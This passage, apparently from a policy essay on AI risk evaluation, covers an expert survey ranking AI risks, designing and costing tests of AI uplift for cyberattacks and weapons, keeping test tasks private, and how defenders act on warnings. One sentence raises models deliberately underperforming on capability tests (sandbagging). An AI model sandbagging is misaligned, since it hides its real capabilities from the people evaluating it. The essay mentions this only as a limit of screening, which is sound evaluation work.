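
Specialists' opinions give another basis for setting priorities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

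| Risk | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order within the table means little, because the severity scores are nearly equal and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Only 27% of the experts put weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns, though it was the most common choice. The percentages are also opinions, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as calibrated frequencies. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, experts greatly overestimated how many people would succeed.

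The study supports developers' attention to weapons and cyberattacks, but it puts biological weapons and hacking in one category, which is too coarse for choosing individual tests. Two of the five risks, competition and concentration of power, depend on how companies and governments behave, so no test of a model can measure them directly.

The objection therefore has force when a developer is choosing which harms to worry about. Developers should base that choice on severity, though estimates of severity are rough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* uses estimates of harm to rank scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but calls those estimates "highly uncertain".

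The record is more useful for designing tests for a given harm than for choosing which harm to test. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns scarce expertise, the same kind of obstacle that agents have begun to remove from processor attacks. Past attacks on computers are a weaker guide when the obstacle is handling living cells or obtaining materials. They offer almost no guidance on harms without precedent, for which developers need the open-ended search for unknown risks that Stelling and colleagues found largely missing.

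### Secrecy and expense

A published list of obstacles that AI is about to remove could show attackers where to invest. The papers behind it are already public, so the additional danger comes from the ranking and the test tasks, which attackers could use for practice. A developer can keep the tasks and the most sensitive rankings private while publishing its method, the areas it tested and the overall scores. Keeping the tasks private also keeps them out of models' training data.

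Too much secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the developer's judgement. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran its safety tests on that model but published only a quick summary of the results. A reasonable compromise would be to give independent evaluators the full results under a confidentiality agreement that lets them publish their conclusions.

The number of tests is a harder problem to solve. Seven attacks with seven stages each make 49 combinations. Testing each combination at three noise levels and three base rates would take 441 tests, which the developer would have to repeat for every important new model.

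Evaluators can rule out many possible tests by concentrating on the resource-intensive stages of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises companies to map how an attack would unfold and identify the stages where AI could help most. One test can also cover several attacks if they share an obstacle, such as adapting published code to an unfamiliar target.

Automated tests are often cheap, too. Once Dipta and colleagues had prepared their guidance, for instance, a working processor attack cost only a few dollars. Trials with people, such as Hong and colleagues', take far more time and money. A developer can use automated tests to find obstacles that appear to be weakening, and keep human trials for those. OpenAI plans a version of this, with frequent automated tests and occasional deeper studies to validate them.

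Inexpensive screening can miss a capability if the testers give the model poor tools or too little time. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Setting the alert threshold well below the dangerous level leaves some room for such errors but also causes more false alarms.

### What defenders can do with a warning

A warning is most useful if it gives defenders time to fix the problem before attackers gain the capability. OpenAI's score on its hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% in about three months. By Verizon's figures, organisations take a median of 43 days to fix a software flaw, so three months would often be enough for an update, but not for redesigning a memory chip or replacing encryption across the internet. Hardware and cryptography tests therefore need much lower alert thresholds.

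Researchers who find a weakness can warn suppliers privately. McDonald and Bar Or did this with Whisper Leak, and four companies fixed it before publication. An AI developer can do the same when its own unreleased model overcomes an obstacle to an attack, then rerun the test to check whether the fix works.

Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest using scores for each stage of an attack to decide which defences to strengthen. Gemini 2.0 Flash's relative success at avoiding detection, for example, is a reason to improve monitoring for intruders already inside a network. They also suggest that security teams rehearse against simulated attackers who use AI where the tests show it helps, and compare defences by how much they raise those attackers' costs.

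Developers can also change how they handle the model. After the Astra results, OpenAI paused work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models and would revise its framework.

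Some weaknesses have no supplier who can fix them. For example, no software update can protect someone whose posts from ten years ago now identify them. An early warning would at least give that person a chance to delete the posts, although copies may survive elsewhere. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought users and the public were most vulnerable to AI risks, but developers and governments were most responsible for addressing them.
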